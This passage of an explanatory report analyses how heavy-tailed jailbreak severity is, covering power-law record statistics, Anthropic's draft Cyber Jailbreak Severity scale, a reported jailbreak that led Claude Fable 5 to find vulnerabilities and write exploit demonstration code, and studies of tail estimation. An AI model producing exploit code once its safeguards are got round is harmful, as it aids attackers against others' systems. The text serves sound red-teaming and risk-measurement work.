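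It isn't clear how well the method would work for jailbreaks. Eshra and colleagues studied responses that were far too long or repetitive, which are easy to score on a scale. If a model refused nearly every request in similar words, the procedure would have very little to rank. Their probabilities also apply to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against treating those probabilities as rates in actual use.

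### How far a new record overshoots the old one

All the trials in the table are about whether a worse case exists or how much it adds to the mean. A developer deciding how much damage to prepare for also needs to know how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. Since scores above the old maximum follow a power law with the same α,

chance that a new record is at least r times the old one = r^(−α)

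This formula does not depend on the number of trials, so at α = 1.25 a new record has a 42% chance of being at least double the old one whether the campaign ran for 1,000 trials or 1 million. At α = 3 the chance is 12.5%. With the exponential tail used earlier, where the typical maximum after 1,000 trials is 100, a new record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 200.

We can use the same ratio to estimate how likely a large number of later attacks is to produce something much worse. Each new trial is r^(−α) times as likely to exceed r times the old maximum as to exceed the old maximum itself. So m trials have about the same chance of exceeding r times the old maximum as m·r^(−α) trials have of exceeding the old maximum, and we can estimate that chance by replacing m with m·r^(−α) in m/(n + m). For example, if α = 2 and r = 10, a million attacks after a 1,000-trial campaign are equivalent to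 10,000, so the chance that at least one is more than ten times as severe as the old maximum is about 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

| Tail exponent α | A new record is at least double | A million attacks after a 1,000-trial campaign produce a case at least 10 times as severe | At least 100 times as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 91% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 97% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 42% | 98% | 76% |
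| 1.1 | 47% | 99% | 86% |

In every row, a million attacks would have a 99.9% chance of beating the old maximum. Even at α = 3, they would have about a 50% chance of beating it tenfold. The chance of beating it a hundredfold differs much more between rows. These figures assume that the power law continues that far above the data and that the later attacks are no better than the testers' own.

### Why the observed maximum is never a strict upper bound

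More trials make cases worse than the worst found so far rarer, but no finite number of trials can rule them out. Glick proves that, for exchangeable trials without ties, the number of records grows without limit as the trials continue, even if the distribution has an upper limit.

No statistical method can calculate a safe margin to add to the observed maximum from the scores alone. Any distribution of severity can be altered so that one trial in a million scores S, whatever it would have scored otherwise. A campaign of 1,000 trials has a 99.9% chance of missing the alteration, in which case its data are the same as they would have been without it. But S can be arbitrarily large. An S of 1 billion adds about 1,000 to the mean, which is ten times the worst score in the example. Running more trials doesn't help, because a larger campaign would miss a rarer alteration with a larger S in the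 same way. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) traces this kind of impossibility, for estimates of the mean, to a 1956 result by the statisticians Bahadur and Savage.

Information from outside the trials, such as a known upper limit on severity, can limit how much scores above the observed maximum add to the mean. If no jailbreak can score above M, they add at most M times the probability that a trial exceeds the observed maximum, which 1,000 trials limit to 0.3% with 95% confidence. If M is 10,000, they add at most about 30. If M is 1 million, they could add about 3,000, and reducing that to 30 would take about 100,000 trials.

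How useful this is depends on how low M can be set. An AI agent that can only spend money from one account can't steal more than the balance, and a developer can lower M by giving the agent an account with less money in it. Nobody knows of a comparably low limit on the harm from help with a biological weapon.

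## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and the Claude Fable 5 case

All the calculations so far treat severity as a number proportional to harm. Nobody has measured real jailbreaks that way, but in July 2026 Anthropic published a draft rating scale on which each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. That is enough to connect ratings to a power law. Anthropic wrote the scale after a single reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide.

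### How one jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12.

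The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. This included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

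Meanwhile, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken model had done. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding requests.

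Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and it had an obvious interest in the jailbreak turning out to be minor. However, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence with Anthropic, and the government then lifted the controls. Fable 5's safeguards also held in a July test by FAR.AI, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, the government shut down a leading model over something a much weaker model could do. Anthropic blames the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is, which leaves developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shares Mythos-class models with defenders.

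### Four axes and five levels

The draft is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raters assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can already do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
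| Ease of weaponization | How much work separates knowing the technique from running an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The total of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes several worked examples, including a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which gets CJS-4, and an example of SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) taken from common tutorials, which gets CJS-0.

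Raters can raise the calculated level if they think the rubric understates the real risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

Adding scores from such different axes makes some sense on a logarithmic scale, where adding corresponds to multiplying. A technique that works on ten times as many targets and gives ten times as much help on each could do about a hundred times the harm. The rule about zero capability gain also fits this reading, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit" but hasn't measured the harm at any level, so "several times more serious" is a design goal that the ratings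 may or may not meet.

A bigger difficulty is that only the first two axes concern severity in the sense used so far. Ease of weaponization includes reliability, since a technique that needs many retries scores low. Discoverability concerns how many attackers will have the technique. Anthropic wants the scale for deciding how fast to respond, and both axes belong in it for that purpose, but they make the worst level found in a campaign harder to interpret. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability but gets the full score if someone posts it online the next day, so its level may rise even though nobody has found anything new.

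Jailbreaks that a campaign misses are presumably harder to find than the ones it catches, so they would tend to score low on this axis. A public jailbreak and an undiscovered one could therefore both be rated CJS-2 but differ a good deal in the harm they make possible, and the undiscovered one would probably be worse.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do without the model, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

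A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. If a jailbreak gets the same behaviour from a present-day model, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak should be rated at or near CJS-0 if Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit demonstration, because the jailbreak then adds almost no capability. The same output from the same prompt might have received a higher level a few years earlier.

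So a jailbreak's level applies at a particular date, and people can't pool ratings from different months as if they came from one distribution. The effect on the tail depends on which jailbreaks lose severity first. If better public tools reduced the severity of every jailbreak by the same factor, the tail exponent α would stay the same, because dividing every value by a constant doesn't change the shape of a power law. If public tools catch up with the easy tasks first, many minor jailbreaks drop to CJS-0 while the serious ones keep their levels. The tail then looks heavier because serious jailbreaks make up a larger share of those still rated above CJS-0.

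### The Frontier Model Forum's version and other scores

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that an industry body is proposing the standard, which gives it a better chance than a single developer would have of getting competitors to rate jailbreaks the same way.

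Ferreira compares the framework to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, describes another 0-to-10 score, meant to rank jailbreaks simply and consistently. 0DIN pays researchers for the jailbreaks they find.

Any scale that gives worse jailbreaks higher scores can rank them, but identifying a power law also requires knowing roughly how many times worse one jailbreak is than another. A score capped at 10 can't follow a power law, since nothing can score twice as high as a 7, but the harm behind the scores still might. The CJS scale is more useful here because Anthropic gave some rough information about these ratios.

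### From levels to a tail exponent

Suppose each level is c times as severe as the one below, and jailbreaks at or above each level are 1/d as frequent as those at or above the level below. Give CJS-1 a severity of 1. A jailbreak k levels higher then has severity x = c^k, and the fraction of jailbreaks at least that severe is d^(−k). Since k = ln x / ln c, this fraction equals

d^(−ln x / ln c) = x^(−ln d / ln c)

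This is a power law, with

**α = ln d / ln c**

If each level is 5 times as severe as the one below it and a tenth as frequent, α is 2.303/1.609, or 1.43. If d equals c, α is 1.

The dividing line is 1 because of how much each level adds to the mean. Going up one level makes cases c times as severe and 1/d times as frequent, so each level contributes c/d times as much to the mean as the level below. With c = 5 and d = 10, each level adds half as much as the last, so the mean stays finite however many levels there are. With c = d, every level adds the same amount, so the mean would be infinite if the levels went on forever.

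| Severity ratio per level | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| c = 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.11 |
| c = 10 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.48 |

The draft's phrase "several times" is vague enough to allow almost anything from a mild problem to a hopeless one. It could reasonably mean a c of 3, 5 or 10. If d is 10, α is then 2.1, 1.43 or 1. By Taleb's formula, the hidden share after 1,000 successful jailbreaks would be about 2.4% at c = 3 and 11% at c = 5. At c = 10, the mean would be infinite.

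Someone could estimate d by counting the jailbreaks at each level. For example, 1,000 jailbreaks might include 900 at CJS-1, 90 at CJS-2, 9 at CJS-3 and 1 at CJS-4. A tenth of the jailbreaks that reach each level would then also reach the next, and the 95% range for d would be about 8.5 to 12. For c = 5, that puts α between 1.3 and 1.6. But 1,000 rated jailbreaks is a lot. With only 30, of which 27 are at CJS-1 and 3 at CJS-2, the range for d is about 4 to 50, and the range for α is 0.9 to 2.5.

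The formula also holds only if c and d are the same at every step. If d gets larger at higher levels, the tail is thinner than a power law's. The CJS scale has only four levels above zero, so there are only three ratios to compare, and in the example the last ratio depends on a single jailbreak.

No company or government body appears to have published the counts by level that this calculation needs. Anthropic said in June that it expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, and that nobody had yet found a universal one. We would expect that order if d is above 1, but d could be 3 or 30. The companies may have better data, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that member firms have shared repositories of jailbreaks with each other.

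Published counts would also have problems, because bounty programmes receive only what people choose to submit. If researchers reported every jailbreak at CJS-2 or above but only a fifth of those at CJS-1, a true ratio of 10 between the first two levels would appear as 2.8. With c = 5, that corresponds to an α of 0.64 and an infinite mean, but only because minor findings went unreported. If the people who find the most serious jailbreaks sell them or keep them, the estimate of α would instead be too high.

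Developers and outsiders may also disagree about the levels. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside reports but contest their severity. Gleave has better access than most, as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. One remedy is to have one group rate all reported jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed in June that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, and the National Security Agency should collect reported jailbreaks, reproduce them and assess their severity. If they also published the totals, others could estimate d from that group's ratings.

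Raters can raise a jailbreak's level but never lower it, and this rule need not distort the tail. Suppose they raised one jailbreak in twenty by one level, regardless of where it started. In the example with 1,000 jailbreaks, the numbers at or above CJS-2, CJS-3 and CJS-4 would each grow by 45%, so the ratios between them would still be 10. Only the ratio between the first two levels would change, from 10 to 6.9. The estimate of α for the upper tail would be wrong if raters were more willing to raise jailbreaks that were already serious. This is likely, because dangerous outputs are one of the listed reasons for raising a level.

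### What a top level leaves out

The obvious objection to applying a power law here is that harm has a ceiling, but the severity scale's upper limit is quite different from the limit on real-world harm.

The scale's highest level is CJS-4, which includes the public prompt that unlocks many offensive tasks. It presumably also includes the jailbreak that Anthropic gives as an example of the most severe class, which attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The second could easily be hundreds of times as harmful as the first, but a developer that reports "worst level found: CJS-4" hasn't distinguished between them. Automatic scorers that give many answers the maximum score cause the same problem.

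How much this matters depends on d. Suppose the power law continues above CJS-4, with c = 5, and an analyst calculates mean severity by counting every CJS-4 jailbreak as 125, the bottom of that level. The result is about 6% below the true mean if d is 10, and 46% below it if d is 6, which makes α about 1.1. The analyst couldn't detect the error from the ratings, because the two cases differ only in how often each level occurs and in what happens above the top level.

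Raters could fix this by adding levels, or by recording an estimate of the harm alongside the level. Either would be difficult, because raters would have to estimate the consequences of attacks that mostly haven't happened.

### A ceiling in the world

The other ceiling is physical, because no cyberattack can destroy more than exists. Severity therefore has some maximum H, so its mean is finite and a tail with α below 1 can't continue forever, but this is less reassuring than it seems.

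Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, studied quantities of this kind, such as war casualties, whose ceiling is so far above most of the data that the data look unbounded. Ignoring the ceiling gives an infinite mean, which is impossible, while simply averaging the data usually gives a mean that is much too low.

Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a lower limit L and a ceiling H for the quantity Y. For deaths in a pandemic, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) sets H at 7.7 billion, the population of the world, because a disease can't kill more people than are alive.
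2. Replace each observation Y with Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). When Y equals L, so does Z. As Y approaches H, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and Z grows without limit.
3. Fit a power-law tail to the values of Z, using extreme-value theory. Z has no ceiling, so an α below 1 is no longer a contradiction.
4. Convert the fitted distribution back into a distribution for Y and calculate its mean. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean.

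The transformation in step 2 barely changes ordinary observations. With L far below H, an event at a thousandth of the ceiling changes by about 0.05%. An event at half the ceiling becomes 0.69H, and one at 99% of it becomes 4.6H. Taleb and Cirillo see this smoothness as the main advantage over cutting the distribution off at H, which makes the tail harder to fit. Statisticians can use the standard tools on the transformed data and account for the ceiling afterwards.

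Suppose an invented severity scale has a lower limit of 1 and a ceiling of 1 billion, and Z follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. The shadow mean is then about 286. A campaign with 1,000 successful jailbreaks would have a typical maximum of about 5,600, and the average score in a typical campaign would be around 30, roughly a tenth of the true mean. More than nine-tenths of the true mean would come from jailbreaks worse than that typical maximum. Because the campaign's worst result would be far below the ceiling, its data would look just like data from a distribution with an infinite mean.

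Cutting the Pareto distribution off sharply at 1 billion would give a mean of 248 instead of 286, so how the ceiling is imposed doesn't change the answer much once α is known. The height of the ceiling matters more, since lowering it to 1 million reduces the shadow mean to 69. But if α is 1.43, a ceiling of 1 million reduces the mean by only 0.3% compared with no ceiling. A ceiling changes the mean a lot only when the tail is so heavy that the mean would otherwise be infinite or nearly so, and the mean then depends on where somebody chose to set the ceiling.

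Real data can show a similar gap. For wars with more than 145,000 casualties, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) calculates a shadow standard deviation of 308 million, about three times the sample standard deviation. The shadow value is finite because a war can't kill more people than there are, but an estimate from the historical record alone would have been far too low.

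Nobody could run this calculation for jailbreaks yet. Fitting the tail of Z requires numbers like the casualty estimates historians have for many wars. Jailbreak raters assign severity levels instead, and few of the jailbreaks they rate have caused measurable damage. The ceiling is also harder to choose than it is for pandemics. If harm is measured in dollars, one possible ceiling is the value of everything people own, which is hundreds of trillions of dollars. Suppose a jailbreak at CJS-1 makes $10,000 of damage possible and each level is five times as severe as the one below. CJS-4 would then begin at $1.25 million, and the ceiling would be about a dozen levels above that.

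## A 2026 test of whether tail shape can be measured in language models

A campaign needs 314 trials to leave only 5% of the mean hidden at α = 2, but 2.1 million at α = 1.25, so a developer needs to know α before planning one. The developer has to estimate α from the campaign's highest scores, which are always few. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested how well such estimates work for language models. Three results about the tail seemed clear from the data but turned out to be errors.

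### Two ways to estimate the tail

The Hill estimator assumes that the tail is a power law. An analyst takes the k highest scores, divides each by the lowest of them, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. In a power law these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α, so the estimate of α is 1 divided by their average. If they average 0.8, the estimate is 1.25.

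The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of k such logarithms has a relative error of about 1/√k. The estimate of α has the same relative error, and therefore a standard error of about α/√k. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) gives the general version, which adds a bias term for distributions that approach a power law only gradually.

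The other method doesn't assume a power law. The analyst picks a high threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed it. Under this distribution, the probability that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index, equal to 1/α for a power law. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). The analyst chooses the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. With n scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. At ξ = 0.8 that is more than twice the Hill estimator's error for the same number of scores, which is the price of letting the data decide between the three kinds of tail.

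Both methods depend on the threshold above which scores count as part of the tail. Ordinary scores distort the estimate if the threshold is too low, and too few scores remain if it is too high. According to *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011), the usual advice is to choose the lowest threshold above which the estimates stop changing. Beirlant, Joossens and Segers (2009) observe in *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that a good fit typically requires a threshold so high that only a small upper fraction of the data is used.

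A poor threshold can mislead more than a small sample, because the standard error doesn't include the bias. *Extreme value theory based confidence intervals for the parameters* (2019) describes a bad case among stable distributions, which sums of heavy-tailed quantities approach. The Hill estimator works reasonably well there for α up to 1.5. As α approaches 2, its estimates are much too high without a million or more observations, because the power law only appears very far out in the tail.

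Overestimating α is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes extreme cases look rarer than they are. If α is really 1.25 and the analyst estimates 1.5, the estimated chance that a tail score exceeds 100 times the threshold is too low by a factor of 3.2. For 10,000 times the threshold, it is too low by a factor of 10. Gösgens and colleagues propose shrinking the Hill estimate. With k = 50, cutting it by 20% lowers the chance of overestimating α from about 50% to under 10%. But the same cut turns an estimate of 1.25 into 1.0, at which the mean is infinite and no campaign is long enough.

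### The interval for a 1,000-trial campaign

Suppose an analyst treats the top 5% of 1,000 scores as the tail, so k is 50, and the Hill estimate is 1.25. The standard error is 1.25/√50, or 0.18, and the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.90 to 1.60. At 1.60, the campaign needs about 2,150 trials in total to leave only 5% of the mean hidden. At 0.90, no finite number is enough. After 1,000 trials, the developer still can't tell whether running more would be enough.

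The next table shows what happens if the campaign grows, the tail is still the top 5%, and the estimate stays at 1.25.

| Trials run | Tail scores (k) | 95% interval for α | Total trials needed for a 5% hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.90 to 1.60 | 2,150 to no finite number |
| 4,000 | 200 | 1.08 to 1.42 | 16,500 to 10^18 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.17 to 1.33 | 126,000 to 440 million |
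| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.22 to 1.28 | 490,000 to 14 million |

After 20,000 trials, the number of trials needed is still uncertain by a factor of about 3,500, even though the interval for α looks fairly narrow.

These figures are also favourable because they assume the tail is already known to be a power law. Without that assumption, a generalized Pareto fit to 50 tail scores with an estimated ξ of 0.8 gives an interval for ξ of 0.30 to 1.30, which corresponds to an α between 0.77 and 3.3. The total needed could then be as low as about 60 trials.

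A real campaign may have fewer than 50 tail scores. If failed attempts score zero, 1,000 attempts at the success rate of Gray Swan's November competition would leave only about 28 usable scores. Using all of them would give an interval from 0.79 to 1.71 and require even the mildest success to lie in the power-law region.

### Four models and five checks

Zhou asked whether ξ measures anything about a language model that simpler statistics miss. Two models might have the same average score and be equally bad in their worst tenth of answers, yet differ in how quickly more extreme answers become rarer. If so, the tail index would be worth reporting as a separate measure of risk.

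The experiment used four open-weight models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model generated one completion for each of the same 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou also scored each completion by how improbable it was according to another language model.

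Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores are practically equal.
3. Each model has enough scores above the threshold, with a minimum of 500.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution fits those scores, according to a standard test of fit.
5. The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves slightly.

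A pair that passed all five would count as different in tail shape only if its two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

### A difference that vanished with more data

An early pilot compared Qwen with a copy whose inputs Zhou had disturbed with random noise, using 2,000 prompts for each. The tail was the top 5% of scores, or 100 per model. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 for the normal model and 0.97 for the disturbed one. The difference of 0.28 was nearly three times the minimum Zhou had set. Both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test.

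With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The difference had shrunk to 0.009.

The standard-error formula explains the false alarm. With 100 tail scores per condition and ξ around 0.8, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.26, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.28. The pilot's interval for the normal model ran from 0.24 to 1.00, which corresponds to α from about 4.3 down to 1, where the mean becomes infinite. A good fit did not make the estimates reliable, because many different curves fit 100 points well.

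### Heavy tails from a capped score

The full runs seemed to show very heavy tails. At the top 5%, the four estimates of ξ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2. Mistral-Nemo's estimate of 1.21 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1.

The cap of 1 on toxicity scores caused the problem. Most completions had toxicity probabilities close to zero, while clearly toxic ones clustered just below 1. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the test of fit for three of the four models. At the top 1%, where this cluster dominates, Mistral-Nemo's estimate of ξ fell to −1.01, which indicates a hard upper limit. At another threshold, the same model and scorer had produced an estimate that implied an infinite mean. Zhou explains the drop with a proof sketch showing that if a fixed share of scores sits at the cap, the estimate tends to −1 as the threshold approaches the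 cap.

The pile-up of scores near the maximum also hides real differences between texts. Detoxify scored a fictional death threat, a football fan's rant and a quotation from an argument between passengers all between 0.995 and 0.998. Human-scored severity levels also hide differences at the top of the scale.

To fix this, Zhou converted each probability s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and one of 0.999 becomes 6.9. For the top 1% of logit scores, the fit was acceptable for all four models and ξ fell to between −0.18 and −0.004. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light.

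That conclusion holds for logits, but it may not carry over to harm. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so logits can have a light tail even when the odds follow a power law. Nobody has shown that the harm from a toxic sentence is proportional to its probability, its odds or its logit. An estimate of ξ applies only to the scale on which it was measured, so for jailbreaks it would matter only if that scale were proportional to harm.

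The second scorer failed for a different reason. Its scores have no cap, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit them for any model at any of the three thresholds tested. The highest scores went to odd text such as fragments of computer code and website boilerplate, so the tail mixed unrelated kinds of text. Jailbreak severity could easily have the same problem. A campaign's worst results might include working malware and instructions for a poison, and there is no particular reason to expect one curve to describe both.

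### One success in thirty comparisons

Zhou compared all six pairs of the four models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%, for a total of 30 comparisons. Only one was positive before the stability check. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap.

Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across a wider range of thresholds, which is larger than the difference found at this threshold, and the pair failed the stability check. An analyst who reported only this threshold would have had a publishable finding. An honest analyst could make this mistake, because trying several thresholds is normal practice and one of them will usually look best.

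No pair passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had means and worst tenths similar enough for a fair comparison. In Zhou's final analysis, they differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou interprets this as a failure to detect a difference between them and does not claim that there is none.

The final analysis may be even weaker than that. It used the top 1% of 30,000 scores per model, or 300 scores, which is below the study's own minimum of 500. With that few scores, the formula in the next part implies that a difference must be about 0.23 or more to have an 80% chance of being detected. Zhou also chose the logit scale and the final threshold after seeing the data. Those choices matter less than they would for a positive result, since no pair passed at any threshold. Still, the study is better evidence that tail estimates go wrong than that the four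 tails are alike.

### How many tail scores a comparison needs

Zhou derives the sample size from the standard error of ξ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δξ between two models, with a 5% risk of a false positive, each model needs at least

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

scores above the threshold. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 from comparing two uncertain estimates. The first two columns of numbers are Zhou's and assume ξ near zero. The other two apply the same formula at ξ = 0.8, which corresponds to α = 1.25. All the prompt counts assume that the tail is the top 5%.

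| Difference in ξ | Tail scores per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts per model | Tail scores per model, ξ = 0.8 | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 1,270 | 25,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 5,080 | 102,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 10,400 | 207,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 20,300 | 406,000 |

Heavier tails require about three times as many scores, so comparisons are hardest where the tail matters most. Zhou also treats these numbers as minimums, because the study's pass rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with known tails, 1,500 scores per model were enough to detect a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. For a true difference of exactly 0.10, the detection rate levelled off at about 46% as the number of scores grew, because about half of the estimates fell below the required 0.10.

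A difference of 0.10 in ξ greatly changes the number of trials a campaign needs. The total needed for a 5% hidden share is about 15,000 trials if ξ is 0.7, 2.1 million if it is 0.8, and about 6 trillion if it is 0.9.

A developer that only wants to know ξ for its own model needs less data than a comparison does. Estimating a ξ of 0.8 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 tail scores with the Hill estimator or 1,250 with the generalized Pareto fit. If those are the top 5% of successful jailbreaks, the campaign needs about 4,900 or 25,000 successes. At a success rate of 2.8%, that takes roughly 180,000 or 890,000 attempts. Each success must also be scored for severity on a scale proportional to harm. Gray Swan's November competition had more than enough successes, but it recorded whether an attack worked rather than how severe it was.

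### Why the result doesn't transfer to jailbreaks

Zhou measured the toxicity of responses to ordinary prompts, not to attempts to get past a safeguard. The score was a classifier's confidence that a text was rude or threatening, which is very different from the damage a working exploit could do. The study is therefore not evidence that jailbreak severity has a light tail, and its early readings of 0.9 to 1.2 are not evidence of a heavy one.

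The tail also depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and their estimates for the same model varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Red-teamers write prompts that no random sample would contain, so there is little reason to expect the tail from their prompts to match the one from everyday text.

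The same sources of error do apply to jailbreaks. Anyone estimating α from jailbreak scores would have less data than Zhou, a scale with a top level, a mixture of different harms, and a threshold they could choose freely.

### A more optimistic study of factual errors

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about severity, but studied factual mistakes. Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions each and had the errors scored from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, with fabricated information at the top. Wang then fitted the slope that seismologists use to describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes when humans rated the errors, and 31 did when language models rated them.

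Models may well differ in how severe their mistakes are. When Wang raised the minimum number of errors above the cut-off from 30 to 200, only 9 models had enough data, but 10 pairs still differed. The shape of the tail is harder to determine. Larger models had heavier tails when the cut-off was chosen separately for each model, but lighter tails when it was fixed. Wang also acknowledges that a bounded scale with eight positive scores cannot support claims about how a tail behaves far out.

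Wang also merged the nine possible scores into five levels, the number on Anthropic's draft scale. This reduced the correlation between the old and new rankings of the models to 0.16, so a five-level rating may be too coarse to recover a tail slope even with plenty of data.

Wang also tried to predict serious errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for 17. The slopes for easy and hard questions were similar on average, but harder questions made errors of every severity more common. A developer that extrapolated from easy attacks to determined ones could also get a prediction that is too low, even with a good estimate of α.

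### The same problem with better data

Banks have measured tails for much longer, and regulators require them to check their estimates against actual losses. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) calculated how long such checks take for forecasts of expected shortfall, which at the 99% level is the average loss on the worst 1% of days.

The check works like a series of bets against the bank's forecast. The tester's imaginary stake grows when losses are worse than the forecast allows and shrinks otherwise. The tester rejects the forecast if the stake reaches a set multiple of its starting value. A multiple of 3.5 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

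In one simulation, large losses followed a power law with ξ = 0.2, but the bank assumed an exponential tail and got everything else right. An 80% chance of detecting the mistake required 3,563 daily observations, or about 14 years of trading. Zhou's formula gives a similar answer. Its sample size is halved here because only one of the two tails is unknown, which leaves 196 tail scores, or 3,920 observations if the tail is the top 5%.

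Checks further out in the tail take longer still. Suppose the bank correctly forecasts the loss level exceeded on one day in a thousand, but its forecast of the average excess above that level is only a tenth of the true figure. With ξ = 0.2, even 6,000 days of data (about 24 years) did not give an 80% chance of detecting this error, because only about six of those days would have losses above that level and the rest contribute almost nothing to the test.

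Oestmann and Dickhaus also prove that no sample size guarantees detection for every possible distribution of losses, just as no number of trials can rule out a worse jailbreak. Banks have an advantage over red-teamers because they record a new loss every trading day, already measured in money.

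## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: what happened when more people attacked

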